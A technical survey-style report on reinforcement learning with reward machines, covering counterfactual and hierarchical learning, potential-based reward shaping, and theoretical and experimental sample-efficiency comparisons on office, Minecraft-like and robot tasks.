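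Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, combined CRM and HER. Their method first copies a trajectory once for each automaton state, as CRM does. It then makes a hindsight copy of each, whose goal is the pair of environment state and automaton state where the trajectory ended. With three automaton states, each real trajectory produces six artificial ones.

They tested CRM and HER together on tasks such as driving a car to one point in a parking lot and then to another. CRM alone usually handled more complex automata well, but it helped little when the car rarely found its goal. HER alone was better at finding goals, although in some tasks it barely improved on the baseline. On one of the hardest parking tasks, only the combination learned a successful policy.

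## How does the machine supply subtasks and intermediate rewards?

Each edge of a reward machine marks a stage of the task, such as getting the coffee. A learner that can see the machine can practise these stages separately, as in hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), though HRM can settle on a worse policy than CRM. The learner can also use automated reward shaping, which calculates how much reward is still to come from each machine state and uses those values to add small rewards along the way. Shaping does not change which policies are optimal.

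### One subtask per edge

HRM builds on options, a standard way to divide a reinforcement learning problem into smaller ones. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent may start the option;
- a policy, which picks the agent's actions while the option is running;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

Toro Icarte and colleagues define one option for each edge of the machine. The option for the edge from u to v can start in any environment state, as long as the machine is in u. It stops when the machine leaves u or the episode ends. The machine state stays the same while the option runs, so the option's policy depends only on the environment state.

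The coffee-and-mail machine has nine edges and therefore nine options. Five change the machine's state: coffee first, mail first, coffee after mail, mail after coffee, and delivery. The other four are for loops that leave the state unchanged. No good policy needs those four, so Toro Icarte and colleagues left such options out of their experiments, along with options for failing, such as breaking a decoration.

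The subtasks "coffee first" and "coffee after mail" need separate policies because if the agent walks over the mail cell on its way to the coffee, it takes the wrong edge in the first case, but nothing changes in the second.

While an option is learning, it receives the machine's usual reward plus a bonus r⁺ when the machine takes the intended edge, or a penalty r⁻ when the machine moves to some other new state. The office experiments used r⁺ = 1 and r⁻ = 0, so an option that took a wrong edge missed the bonus but received no added penalty.

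Every environment step trains all the options at once, much as CRM updates every machine state. For example, a move onto a coffee cell gives both coffee options a bonus and ends the "mail first" option without a bonus. The same move is an ordinary step for the "mail after coffee" and delivery options.

When an option stops, a higher policy picks the next edge. It learns from the machine's rewards without the bonuses. If the option for the edge to v started in (s, u), ran for n steps, earned a discounted reward R and stopped in (s′, u′), the update is

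Q(s, u, v) ← Q(s, u, v) + α [ R + γⁿ max Q(s′, u′, v′) − Q(s, u, v) ]

In the coffee-and-mail task, the higher policy's only real decision is whether to get the coffee or the mail first, because each later machine state has a single useful edge. The policy can choose differently in different cells.

### Why the options can learn quickly

With the cross-product baseline, the agent gets no reward until it has collected both items and delivered them. With the coffee option, it gets a bonus the first time it reaches a coffee cell, and the value of that bonus has to spread back over only a short route. The higher policy also has few decisions to learn. A 20-move delivery involves three choices of option, so the final reward can spread back to the start in about three episodes instead of 20.

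In the combination lock, CRM needed about 80 random presses because the value of the final reward had to pass back through every position. With HRM, the first press of a button earns a bonus at every position where that button is correct, so the agent has learned all 20 correct edges once it has tried all four buttons. This takes about eight random presses on average.

HRM also helps in the running robot's second task, where CRM gave unreliable results because only point F carries a reward. HRM's options add a bonus at each earlier point.

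Splitting the task into options doesn't save memory. The five useful coffee-and-mail options have 5 × 432 = 2,160 action values and the higher-level policy has another 540, for a total of 2,700, compared with 1,728 for CRM.

### Why the nearest coffee can be the wrong one

HRM can converge to a suboptimal policy even with tables and unlimited training. In the example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent goes to the nearest coffee cell, although a cell farther away would make the whole delivery shorter. Suppose the distances are as follows, with γ = 0.9:

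| | Near coffee | Far coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the start to the coffee | 3 | 5 |
| Steps from the coffee to the office | 9 | 4 |
| Return of the coffee option (bonus of 1) | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Return of the whole task | 0.31 | 0.43 |

The coffee option ends at the coffee, so its return leaves out the walk to the office, and it learns to choose the near coffee. The higher policy can't correct this, because both coffee cells trigger the same edge and that edge has only one option. A larger bonus wouldn't help, since it would multiply both option returns by the same factor. CRM's values include the delivery reward, which makes them 0.31 for the near coffee and 0.43 for the far one, so CRM learns to use the far coffee.

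The robot's speed at the end of an option can matter as well as its position. When the running robot has to turn around at each end of its course, the options get it there at full speed and it overshoots. With CRM, the robot learns to slow down before the turn.

*Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026) describes when this problem can arise in general. If the same label can occur in several environment states, and finishing the task takes longer from some of them than from others, the option that reaches the label fastest may end in a state from which the rest of the task takes longer.

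A policy is recursively optimal if it solves each subtask as well as possible on its own, and hierarchically optimal if no other way of choosing among the given options does better. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) proves that Q-learning over the options of a hierarchical reward machine converges to a hierarchically optimal policy if each option has some chance of completing its edge. It adds that full optimality requires options that are optimal for their own subtasks. The coffee example shows that such options are not sufficient, because the overall policy is not optimal even though the coffee option takes the shortest route to a coffee cell.

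HRM can also lose reward by committing to an edge. If the agent sets out for the coffee and slips toward the mail, getting the mail first may now be quicker, but the higher policy doesn't choose again until the machine state changes. Liu and Jing (2026) measured this loss in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, using a small gridworld with a reward of −1 per step. An agent that always finished its current subtask had an expected return of −12. Letting the same policy choose again at every step raised this to −11, and retraining the policy for step-by-step choices raised it to −8.

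Liu and Jing still recommend some commitment to a chosen subtask while the agent gathers experience, because long subtasks take it to places that single random moves rarely reach. However, choosing again at every step would not fix the coffee route, because the agent would still have only one coffee option.

### Options that account for the rest of the task

One remedy is to give each coffee cell its own label and its own option, so that the higher policy can compare the two complete routes. *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of separation in its proof of optimality. The proof assumes that each subgoal is true in exactly one environment state, that every step has a negative reward, and that episodes end only when the task is complete.

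Their framework trains one option per subgoal instead of one per edge. With one coffee cell, the coffee-and-mail task would need three options, for coffee, mail and office. For every starting state, the agent estimates how much reward an option will earn and where it will stop, discounted by how long it takes. Value iteration over the task's automaton then finds the best sequence of options. The options don't depend on the automaton, so a new task with the same subgoals took 10 to 50 rounds of planning and no new environment steps.

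The single-state condition fails in continuous environments. In tests with simulated robot arms, the subgoals were spherical regions, and an arm could save time by swinging through one region toward the next. Policies trained separately for each machine state learned to do this and eventually earned higher returns, but training them took about ten times as many steps.

In *Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks*, Kuric, Infante and colleagues (2024) train an agent without fixing one policy per subgoal in advance. The agent learns a set of policies that includes an optimal one for any weighting of the places where a subtask can end. Planning on the automaton then supplies the weights. In the coffee example, each coffee cell's weight would be the value of starting the walk to the office from there, which is 0.9⁸ = 0.43 for the near cell and 0.9³ = 0.73 for the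 far cell. Discounting these for the steps to reach the coffee gives 0.31 and 0.43, the returns of the whole task. Kuric and colleagues prove that if the policies in the set are optimal, the combined policy is globally optimal, even when moves have random outcomes.

Another approach is to give an option's neural network the sequence of later subgoals as an input, as in *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (Xu and Fekri, 2022). In the paper's example, an agent has to collect wood, then a diamond, then an axe, and each move gives a reward of -0.1. Going to the nearest wood makes the whole route longer, and with a limit of 12 moves per episode it makes the task impossible. An option trained with the later subgoals as input goes to the other wood. The drawback is that the option has to learn "wood, then diamond" and "wood, then axe" as different tasks, although the network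 can share some of what it learns between them.

*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a smaller change by adding the estimated value of the state where an option stops to the option's return, which also includes ordinary rewards and a stopping bonus. This helps only if the bonus is small enough. In the coffee example, a bonus of 1 would still favor the near cell, and only a bonus below about 0.76 would favor the far one.

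The short-sighted policy can also be a starting point for further learning. In *Skill Machines* (2022), Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues first train an agent on basic skills, such as reaching each kind of object. Value iteration over the reward machine then identifies the most valuable edge in each machine state, and the agent combines its skills to take that edge while avoiding edges that lead to failure. For coffee delivery, it combines "reach coffee" with "avoid decorations". The resulting policy always completes the task if the environment is deterministic and the agent can trigger every transition from anywhere.

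The policy may not take the shortest route, though. Planning on the machine alone ignores the map, so in the coffee-and-mail task both orders have the same value, 0.81, wherever the agent is. HRM's higher policy would at least learn which order is better from each cell. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore let the agent continue with ordinary Q-learning. The combined skills guide its behavior at first, then its own Q-values gradually take over, and the usual convergence guarantee applies.

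### When the machine excludes the best route

CRM's guarantee covers only the rewards the machine specifies. If the machine requires coffee before mail when either order would do, CRM will learn the best coffee-first policy, even where getting the mail first is shorter. Software that generates a machine from a plan can easily add an unnecessary ordering requirement like this.

*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) builds a machine from all the plans for a goal instead of one. In its bridge-building task, an agent can combine wood and iron in a factory or wood and grass in a toolshed, and it can collect the materials in either order. That makes two partial-order plans, which leave the order of collection open, and four fully ordered ones. The combined machine has eight states besides the goal, because it records the order of collection. In the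 worst case, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of high-level actions.

The combined machine allows every policy that a one-plan machine allows, so its best policy can't be worse. That policy is optimal for the task itself if the planning model includes every event that the shortest solution needs. If the model left out grass, for example, the agent might never learn about the rope bridge.

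Because of the extra freedom, agents with the combined machine converged more slowly in all three test tasks but reached higher rewards than agents with one-plan machines. In one run, where the task was to get either gold or a gem, the agent with the combined machine chose the gem and finished in 60 steps. An agent that had to get gold using a rope bridge took 63 steps, and one that had to use an iron bridge still couldn't complete the task after 10 million training steps.

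### Extra rewards from the machine's own values

HRM's bonus can change which policy is best because it doesn't account for anything after the edge. Automated reward shaping adds rewards without changing which policy is best. To calculate these rewards, Toro Icarte and colleagues first treat the machine as a small MDP, with machine states as its states and labels as its actions. They assume that the agent can produce any label it chooses in one step.

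For coffee delivery with γ = 0.9, the value of u₁ (has coffee) is v(u₁) = 1, because the office label earns 1 and ends the task. The value of u₀ (no coffee yet) is v(u₀) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Terminal states have a value of 0. The method then defines a potential Φ(u) = −v(u) and adds an extra reward to each step from u to u′:

extra reward = γ Φ(u′) − Φ(u)

| Step | Machine's reward | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
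| wait without coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 |
| get the coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 |
| wait with coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 |
| break a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| break a decoration with coffee | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| deliver the coffee | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

"Waiting" means any move that leaves the machine state unchanged. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that the agent has an incentive to get the coffee because each later step then earns 0.1 instead of 0.09. The other figures look less sensible, because getting the coffee itself earns nothing extra, while breaking a decoration earns 0.9 or 1.

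### Why the optimal policies stay the same

Breaking a decoration doesn't pay in the long run, because it ends the episode and the agent gives up all later extra rewards. When we add up the discounted extra rewards over T steps, each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the two ends:

total extra reward = γᵀ Φ(u_T) − Φ(u₀)

If the episode ends in a terminal state, Φ(u_T) is 0 and the discounted sum of the extra rewards is −Φ(u₀) = 0.9. In the five-step delivery from the start of this report, the extra rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, which sum to 0.9 after discounting. An agent that breaks a decoration on its first move also gets 0.9, as does one that wanders forever without coffee, because it gets 0.09 per step and 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9.

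Shaping therefore raises the return of every policy by the same amount. The five-step delivery goes from 0.66 to 1.56, the other two go from 0 to 0.9, and the gap is still 0.66. Ng and colleagues proved this result for ordinary MDPs in 1999. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that once the learner's state includes the machine state, the potential is a fixed function of that state, as the proof requires.

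*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that, in finite episodes, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if every terminal state has a potential of zero. Giving broken decorations a lower potential than deliveries would therefore act as a penalty and could change the optimal policy.

Time limits can break this rule. If an episode stops after five steps and the agent still has no coffee, the extra rewards add up to 0.9 − 0.9⁵ × 0.9 = 0.37. A learner that treated the time limit as a real ending would prefer breaking a decoration immediately, which earns 0.9, to searching for five steps. Setting the potential to zero at the time limit removes the difference.

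### What shaping changes for the learner

In tabular Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as changing the starting values. Suppose one learner uses the shaped rewards, and another uses the original rewards but starts with Φ(u) added to each of its Q-values. Given the same experience, their Q-values always differ by Φ(u). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so both learners prefer the same actions.

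Toro Icarte and colleagues started every Q-value at 2 in their office experiments. For coffee delivery, shaping was therefore equivalent to starting at 1.1 without coffee and 1.0 with it. True values cannot exceed 0.9 without coffee or 1 with it, so the agent still tried untested actions but had much less overestimation to correct. If the values had started at 0, the same potential could have hurt exploration, because the first move that left the machine state unchanged would earn 0.09 and look better than all the untried ones.

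The potential is the same in every cell, so it doesn't guide the agent toward the coffee. It also treats each edge as a single step. *RM-VLM* (2026), which generates reward machines from written task descriptions, addresses both problems. It uses a smaller discount factor when it solves the machine, because one edge usually takes many environment steps. If each edge took ten steps, a suitable factor would be 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. It also uses a vision-language model to estimate how close the agent is to triggering the next edge, and adds a second potential based on that estimate. The distance rewards in numeric reward machines also guide the agent within a stage, but they are not differences of potentials, so they can change which policy is best.

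If labels are unreliable, the agent may not know the current machine state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* averages the potentials of the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. An agent with a 50% chance of having coffee would have a potential of −0.95.

The guarantee covers which policies are optimal, but a learner may still fail to find one in the available time. *RECREG* (2026), which presents a method for keeping agents within safety rules, tested two potentials based on an automaton. The one computed by value iteration made learning slightly less stable, and the agent ended with a suboptimal policy. The other, based on the shortest path through the automaton, made learning more stable, and the agent reached an optimal policy.

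## How many samples can exposed structure save in theory?

In theory, a learner that uses the machine's structure can need up to about |U| times fewer environment steps than the cross-product baseline. This figure comes from comparing the two algorithms' worst-case guarantees. Nobody has proved that every learner that ignores the structure needs |U| times as many steps.

### Learning the environment once

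The transition probabilities for augmented states are the product of two factors:

P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(u′ | u, ℓ)

Here ℓ is the label of the step. The first factor describes the environment and does not contain u. The second describes the machine and is always 0 or 1 in an ordinary reward machine.

If moves in the office sometimes slip sideways, the cross-product baseline has to estimate each move's slip probability separately for every machine state. A learner that uses the factorisation needs only one estimate per move. With four machine states, the baseline's transition table has 432 × 432 × 4 = 746,496 entries, while a table for the environment alone has 108 × 108 × 4 = 46,656.

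### Two kinds of unknown in QR-Max

QR-Max, the algorithm presented in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, uses the factorisation to bound the number of samples. It extends an older algorithm, R-Max, which counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Until a state-action pair has m visits, R-Max treats it as unknown and assigns it the highest possible return, which encourages the agent to explore unknown pairs. After m visits, R-Max uses the observed frequencies instead and computes a new plan.

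When R-Max runs on augmented states, it has |S||U||A| unknowns, each needing m visits. QR-Max keeps two separate lists:

- |S||A| environment components, one for each state and action, which need m_E visits each;
- |S||U| machine components, one for each machine state and arrival state, which need m_U visits each.

The agent sees the current machine state but has neither the rules nor the labels, so it has to find out what the machine does on each arrival. In a deterministic machine, one visit reveals this, so m_U = 1. The total number of samples is

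N = |S||A| m_E + |S||U| m_U

The paper's experiments used m_E = 39, a value chosen by trial. For an office with 108 cells and four actions, the totals are:

| Machine states | R-Max on pairs | QR-Max | QR-Max with known rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67,392 | 17,280 | 16,848 |
| 64 | 1,078,272 | 23,760 | 16,848 |

QR-Max needs 3.9 times fewer samples with four machine states and 45 times fewer with 64. If the agent already knows the rules, as in the variant QR-MaxRM, it needs no samples to learn the machine, and the factor is exactly |U|, the number of machine states. These totals do not convert directly into training steps, because one step can supply a sample of each kind and the agent also spends steps moving to places it has not tested enough.

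The saving depends on noise in the environment. If every move were deterministic and the agent knew this, one visit to each component would be enough. R-Max would then need 1,728 samples and QR-Max 432 + 432 = 864, so the saving would be only a factor of two. For very large machines, QR-Max spends most of its samples learning the rules, and with m_E = 39 the factor can never exceed 4 × 39 = 156. An agent that could see labels would have to learn only 64 × 9 = 576 rules for the larger machine, compared with 6,912 machine components without them.

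The formal guarantee limits the number of steps at which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than optimal. With probability at least 1 − ρ, that number is at most on the order of

(h / p) × N × log(N / ρ)

Here h is the number of steps after which discounting makes later rewards negligible. In the proof, the agent plans with accurate estimates wherever it has enough data, so if its policy is still poor, the cause must be its optimism about some unknown component. It then has probability at least p of reaching an unknown component within h steps, and each time it does, it uses up one of the N visits. The agent therefore can't follow poor policies for long before no unknown components remain.

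The guarantee requires far more than 39 visits. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, a maximum reward of 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the proof's threshold is about 27 million visits per state-action pair. The limit on poor steps is then about 10¹⁴, before including the logarithm. The ratio of the two algorithms' totals is more informative than either total, and with thresholds this high it is almost exactly |U|.

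A version for continuous states, called Bucket-QR-Max, uses a hash function to group nearby states into buckets. Its bound has the same form, with the number of buckets in place of |S|, provided that each bucket is small and that nearby states behave alike. The hash function makes oversized buckets unlikely but doesn't rule them out. Labels can also differ within a bucket. If a bucket straddles the office doorway, the machine could react differently to two arrivals in it, one inside the office and one outside.

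### From regret to steps

The other main bounds concern regret. In the average-reward setting, the agent acts without episodes or discounting, and its regret after T steps is T times the best long-run average reward, minus the reward it collected. If the regret is at most √(C T), the average loss per step is at most √(C / T), so the number of steps needed to reach a given average loss is proportional to C. A factor of |U| therefore multiplies the number of steps by |U| if it is inside the square root and by |U|² if it is outside.

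These bounds also depend on the diameter D, which measures how long the agent takes to recover from a mistake. D is the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one augmented state to another, for the pair where this takes longest. It has to be finite, so the task must be able to restart. A patrol task restarts naturally, but a reward machine for coffee delivery would need a transition from delivery back to u₀.

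Some pairs of environment state and machine state can be unreachable even if the agent can reach every environment state and the machine can reach every machine state. Suppose an environment alternates between two cells and a machine alternates between two states, both changing at every step. An agent that starts in (s₀, u₀) goes to (s₁, u₁) and back, so it never reaches (s₀, u₁).

### Bounds for average reward

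*Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) gave the first regret bounds designed for reward machines. Its algorithm, UCRL-RM, builds on UCRL2, which keeps a range of plausible values for each transition probability. UCRL2 follows the policy that would do best under the most favorable plausible values, and replans when the number of trials for some state and action has doubled. When UCRL2 runs on augmented states, it keeps separate ranges for every combination of s, u and a, whereas UCRL-RM keeps them only for each combination of s and a. UCRL-RM is given the machine's rules and rewards, and its current state at every step, so only the environment's transition probabilities are unknown.

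Each algorithm has a simpler version and a sharper one. For the sharper versions, let M be the number of possible next states, added up over all state-action pairs. If each move in the office can end in up to three cells, M is at most 432 × 3 = 1,296. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

- UCRL2 on augmented states: D √(|U| M T)
- UCRL-RM: at most D √(M T)

The second bound is smaller by a factor of √|U|, which corresponds to |U| times fewer steps.

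The simpler regret bounds differ by a factor of |U|, which shrinks to √|U| once log T is much larger than the number of augmented states. For the coffee-and-mail task, that would take more than 10¹⁸⁷ steps, so the relevant factor is |U|. Part of that factor comes from a loose analysis of the baseline. The simpler bound for UCRL2 grows with the total number of augmented states, even if each move can lead to only a few of them, so the sharper bounds give a fairer comparison.

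In a probabilistic reward machine, a label can lead to different machine states at random. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, give the example of an agent doing laundry. The washing machine starts with probability 0.95 if the agent has an access card and 0.01 if it doesn't. Their algorithm, UCRL-PRM, observes the reward machine's state and the labels but has to estimate the reward machine's transition probabilities as well as the environment's.

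The bound for its sharper version is on the order of

D √( (|S||A| K + |U| E K′) T )

where K is the largest number of possible next environment states, K′ is the same for machine states, and E is the largest number of labels that matter in any machine state. UCRL2's bound has |S||U||A| K in place of the sum if the machine is in fact deterministic. For an office with K = 3, E = 9 and K′ = 1, the sum is 1,332 with four machine states, and the product is 5,184. With 64 machine states they are 1,872 and 82,944. The implied savings in steps are factors of 3.9 and 44, almost the same as for QR-Max, because both algorithms learn the environment and the machine separately.

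This saving appears in the guarantee only after a very long time, because the full bound has another term that grows slowly with T but is proportional to |U|²|S|². With 64 machine states, that term's coefficient is about 1.7 billion times D. Planning is also harder than in UCRL-RM, because two sets of uncertain probabilities are multiplied together, and finding the most favorable combination is NP-hard in general. Bourel and colleagues avoid this by adding the two error margins, which gives a somewhat larger set of plausible models that the algorithm can search efficiently.

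### A smaller diameter

UCRL-RM can do better than the bound above when the machine changes only a little at each step. An error in an estimated transition probability matters only if the possible next states differ in value. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent in the worse of two states can travel to the better one, losing at most 1 per step. The values therefore differ by at most the expected length of that trip.

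UCRL2's analysis allows for the longest trip anywhere, which is D. But from a pair (s, u), the machine can move only to the states that labels available at s lead to. Let B(s, u) be the set of those machine states. Bourel and colleagues define the RM-restricted diameter of (s, u) as

D(s, u) = the longest fastest trip between augmented states whose machine states are in B(s, u)

The trip itself may pass through other machine states.

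Their example has two environment states and a machine whose |U| states form a ring. At every step, the agent lands in s₁ with probability 1/w and otherwise in s₀, so it waits w steps on average between visits to s₁. Nothing happens to the machine in s₀. In s₁, one action moves the machine clockwise and the other moves it counterclockwise. The longest trip goes halfway around the ring:

D = ⌊|U| / 2⌋ w + w / (w − 1)

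From s₁, the machine can reach only the two neighboring states, which are two moves apart, so D(s₁, u) = 2w + w / (w − 1). In s₀ the machine doesn't move, and D(s₀, u) is about w. For w = 10, this gives:

| Machine states | D | D(s₁, u) | D(s₀, u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | 21 | 10 |
| 16 | 81 | 21 | 10 |
| 64 | 321 | 21 | 10 |

The restricted diameters stay the same as the ring grows, but D grows with |U|. For large rings, D is about |U|/4 times D(s₁, u) and |U|/2 times D(s₀, u).

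Bourel and colleagues conclude that in cases like this, UCRL-RM's regret bound can be smaller than UCRL2's by a factor of up to |U|^(3/2), or 512 for 64 machine states. In the ring itself, the gain is much smaller. The sharper bound for UCRL-RM has two terms:

√(C T) + D √T

where C adds up the number of next states for every state-action pair, each multiplied by the square of the largest restricted diameter for that environment state. For the ring with 64 machine states, √C is about 45, but D is 321 and still multiplies the second term. That term covers chance variation in where the agent ends up, which accurate estimates don't remove. The sum is 366, compared with D √(|U| M) = 6,292 for UCRL2, so the bounds differ by a factor of about 17. A larger environment would make the first term larger relative to the second, and the restricted diameters would then matter more.

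### Bounds for episodes

Lin and Zhang study episodes of fixed length H. Their algorithm, UCBVI-PRM, works with probabilistic machines but assumes that the agent knows the machine's transition probabilities and rewards. It adds a bonus to each action's estimated value so that the agent tries actions it knows little about, and reduces the bonus as the number of trials grows.

To avoid a separate bonus for every machine state, the algorithm first averages over what the machine will do. If V(s′, u′) is the estimated value of an augmented state, then

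W(u, s, a, s′) = Σ P(u′ | u, L(s, a, s′)) V(s′, u′)

with the sum taken over u′. The learner knows these machine probabilities, so the only transition it still has to estimate is the one from s to s′. The bonus can therefore use the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, whatever the machine state was. Suppose it has done so 400 times, spread evenly over four machine states. A baseline with separate counts has only 100 trials for each. Bonuses shrink roughly with the square root of the count, so the baseline's bonus would be about twice as large.

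With probability at least 1 − ρ, the regret of UCBVI-PRM is at most

72 ι √(H|S||A|T) + 2500 ι² H² |S|² |A|^(3/2) + 4H √(ι T)

where ι = ln(6|U||S||A|T / ρ). The number of machine states appears only inside this logarithm. After 2 × 10¹⁴ steps in the office, going from four machine states to 64 would raise the leading term by about 6%. In a bound proportional to √|U|, the same change would multiply it by four.

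The leading term determines the growth rate only if T is at least H³|S|³|A|² and |S||A| is at least H. For the office with 20-step episodes, the first condition requires 1.6 × 10¹¹ steps. If the reward per step is at most 1, no learner can lose more than T, and the bound's constants are so large that it falls below T only after about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps. Like Lin and Zhang's bound for exploration without rewards, this one is too loose to predict training times.

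The algorithms start with different knowledge, which makes their bounds hard to compare directly. All four see the current machine state.

| Algorithm | Setting | Known about the machine | Still to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-Max | discounted rewards | nothing else | environment, machine rules and rewards |
| UCRL-RM | average reward | rules and rewards | environment |
| UCRL-PRM | average reward | labels and rewards | environment, machine's transition probabilities |
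| UCBVI-PRM | fixed-length episodes | transition probabilities and rewards | environment |

Both UCRL algorithms can also learn the rewards, at the cost of slightly more regret.

### How the number of machine states can return

Every algorithm needs samples to learn the environment. A one-state reward machine can express an ordinary Markovian reward, so reward-machine tasks include the hardest ordinary MDPs with |S| states. In the episodic setting, worst-case regret must therefore grow at least as fast as √(H|S||A|T), which matches the leading term of UCBVI-PRM's regret bound up to logarithmic factors.

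That expression doesn't include |U|, but H often grows with |U| because a task with more stages usually takes longer. If each stage takes about five steps, H is about 5|U| and the leading term becomes √(5|U||S||A|T).

For average reward, Bourel and colleagues state a lower bound of order √(D|S||A|T), which applies even if the learner knows the machine. This bound can still depend on |U| through D. In the example they use in the proof, D is 1.5 |U| d, where d is the diameter of the environment alone, so the bound is proportional to √|U|.

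In this example, the agent repeatedly chooses among about |S||A| options. Each leads to place A or place B with equal probability, except for one that leads to A slightly more often. The reward machine has two loops that meet at u₀. If the agent goes through A when the machine is in u₀, the machine enters a loop that gives a reward of 1 at every step spent in A or B. If the agent goes through B instead, the machine enters a loop of about the same length that gives no reward. Each further choice moves the machine one state along its loop, whatever the agent picks, so only the choice at u₀, made once per lap, affects the reward.

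The proof has a gap when |U| is large, because it counts only the choices at u₀ as evidence about which option is best. The environment's probabilities are the same in every machine state, so the agent can also test options during the rest of the lap, about |U|/2 times per lap, without losing reward. With those tests included, the example supports a lower bound of only about √(D|S||A|T / |U|), which is proportional to √(d|S||A|T) and no longer grows with |U|. A different machine, in which such tests reduced the reward, might restore the stated bound.

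The upper bounds still contain D, which can grow in proportion to |U|, as it does in the ring, so it is unclear how much of this growth a better algorithm could avoid. Bourel and colleagues (2023) called a lower bound that depends explicitly on |U| an interesting but very challenging goal.

### Does the baseline really do worse?

Lin and Zhang claim that an ordinary algorithm running on augmented states can achieve a regret bound no better than √(H|U||S||A|T), which would be √|U| times their own leading term. They get this figure by using |S||U| as the number of states in the lower bound for ordinary MDPs.

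Bourel and colleagues explain why substituting |S||U| for the number of states in the lower bound for ordinary MDPs fails. The proof of that bound constructs worst-case MDPs whose transition probabilities do not factor into an environment part and a machine part, so no reward machine could produce them. The bound means that no algorithm can guarantee less regret on every MDP with |S||U| states, but an algorithm that ignores the structure might still do better on the MDPs that have it.

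For some algorithms, the gap follows from their design. Suppose a room has four doors that open with different unknown probabilities, and the agent has to get through a door 64 times to earn a reward. The machine needs 64 states to count the passages. R-Max on augmented states uses an estimate only after m visits to that exact state-action pair, so with m = 39 it needs 64 × 4 × 39 = 9,984 trials to learn about the doors in every machine state. If counts are pooled across machine states, 4 × 39 = 156 trials are enough. But a neural network that takes s and u as separate inputs might learn to generalize from one passage to the next without being given the factorization.

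A lower bound for individual tasks would be a better test. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives one for each MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A researcher could compute it for the augmented states of a particular task, then compare it with a similar bound for learners that only have to handle processes that factor. The difference would show how much regret ignoring the structure adds on that task. Lin and Zhang's paper and the 2024 paper by Bourel and colleagues appeared before this lower bound and rely on worst-case bounds.

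### No comparable bounds for CRM or HRM

Nobody appears to have proved a bound of this kind for CRM or HRM. Toro Icarte and colleagues' convergence proof for tabular CRM gives no rate, and neither does the guarantee for counterfactual updates in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes CRM as multiplying the rate of data acquisition by |U|, which is true of updates but not of environment samples.

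Any useful bound for CRM would have to specify how the agent explores. With a single machine state, CRM is Q-learning, so with random exploration it could need exponentially many episodes to open a combination lock built into the environment. CRM pools experience across machine states much as UCRL-RM does, so a saving of up to a factor of |U| seems plausible with a better exploration rule.

In the earlier example with two coffee cells, HRM loses about 0.12 in discounted return on every delivery, however long it trains. Its total loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of deliveries, while the bounds for UCRL-RM and UCBVI-PRM grow only with the square root of T. A bound of that form for HRM would have to measure its loss against the best policy its options allow, and would also have to account for the time HRM spends learning those options.

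## How many samples has it saved in experiments?

In experiments on small grids, learners that didn't share experience between machine states needed roughly 1.5 to 12 times as many steps as learners that did, and the gap grew with the number of machine states. In one robot task with rare rewards, the cross-product baseline learned nothing, so the saving can't be expressed as a ratio. CRM and HRM also do more computation per step than the baseline, and nobody appears to have measured how much of their advantage comes from the extra updates.

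### The 2022 experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the baseline, CRM and HRM in four environments. One was a Minecraft-like grid with ten crafting tasks, such as collecting wood and iron to build a bridge.

| Environment | Tasks | Underlying algorithm | Runs per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office gridworld | 4 | tabular Q-learning | 60 |
| Minecraft-like grid | 10 | tabular Q-learning | 60 (10 maps, 6 trials each) |
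| Water world | 10 | deep Q-learning | 20 (10 maps, 2 trials each) |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 2 | DDPG | 20 |

In the first three environments, the agent moved on to the next task after every episode in one experiment and learned a single task in another. The robot learned its two tasks separately.

They measured the average reward per step, scaled so that 1 was the optimal value or, in the water world, the best run's value. Their 2018 paper had used the discounted return, which exaggerates small differences. If an optimal policy takes 100 steps and HRM's takes 104, HRM scores 0.96 on the newer measure, but would score 0.66 on the older one with γ = 0.9 and 0.41 with γ = 0.8.

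CRM and HRM beat the baseline in every experiment. CRM soon learned to solve all four office tasks optimally, while HRM improved faster at first but settled on slightly worse policies. The pattern was the same in the Minecraft-like grid and the water world with ten tasks. The paper reports these results as learning curves and doesn't calculate how many steps were saved.

On the robot's lap task, CRM completed 9 laps per episode on average by the end of training and HRM about 6, because HRM overshot its turns. The baseline was no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing. HRM did better on the second task, where only the last of five points carries a reward. It reached that point in under 90 steps. CRM took 120 steps in some runs, but its results were unreliable.

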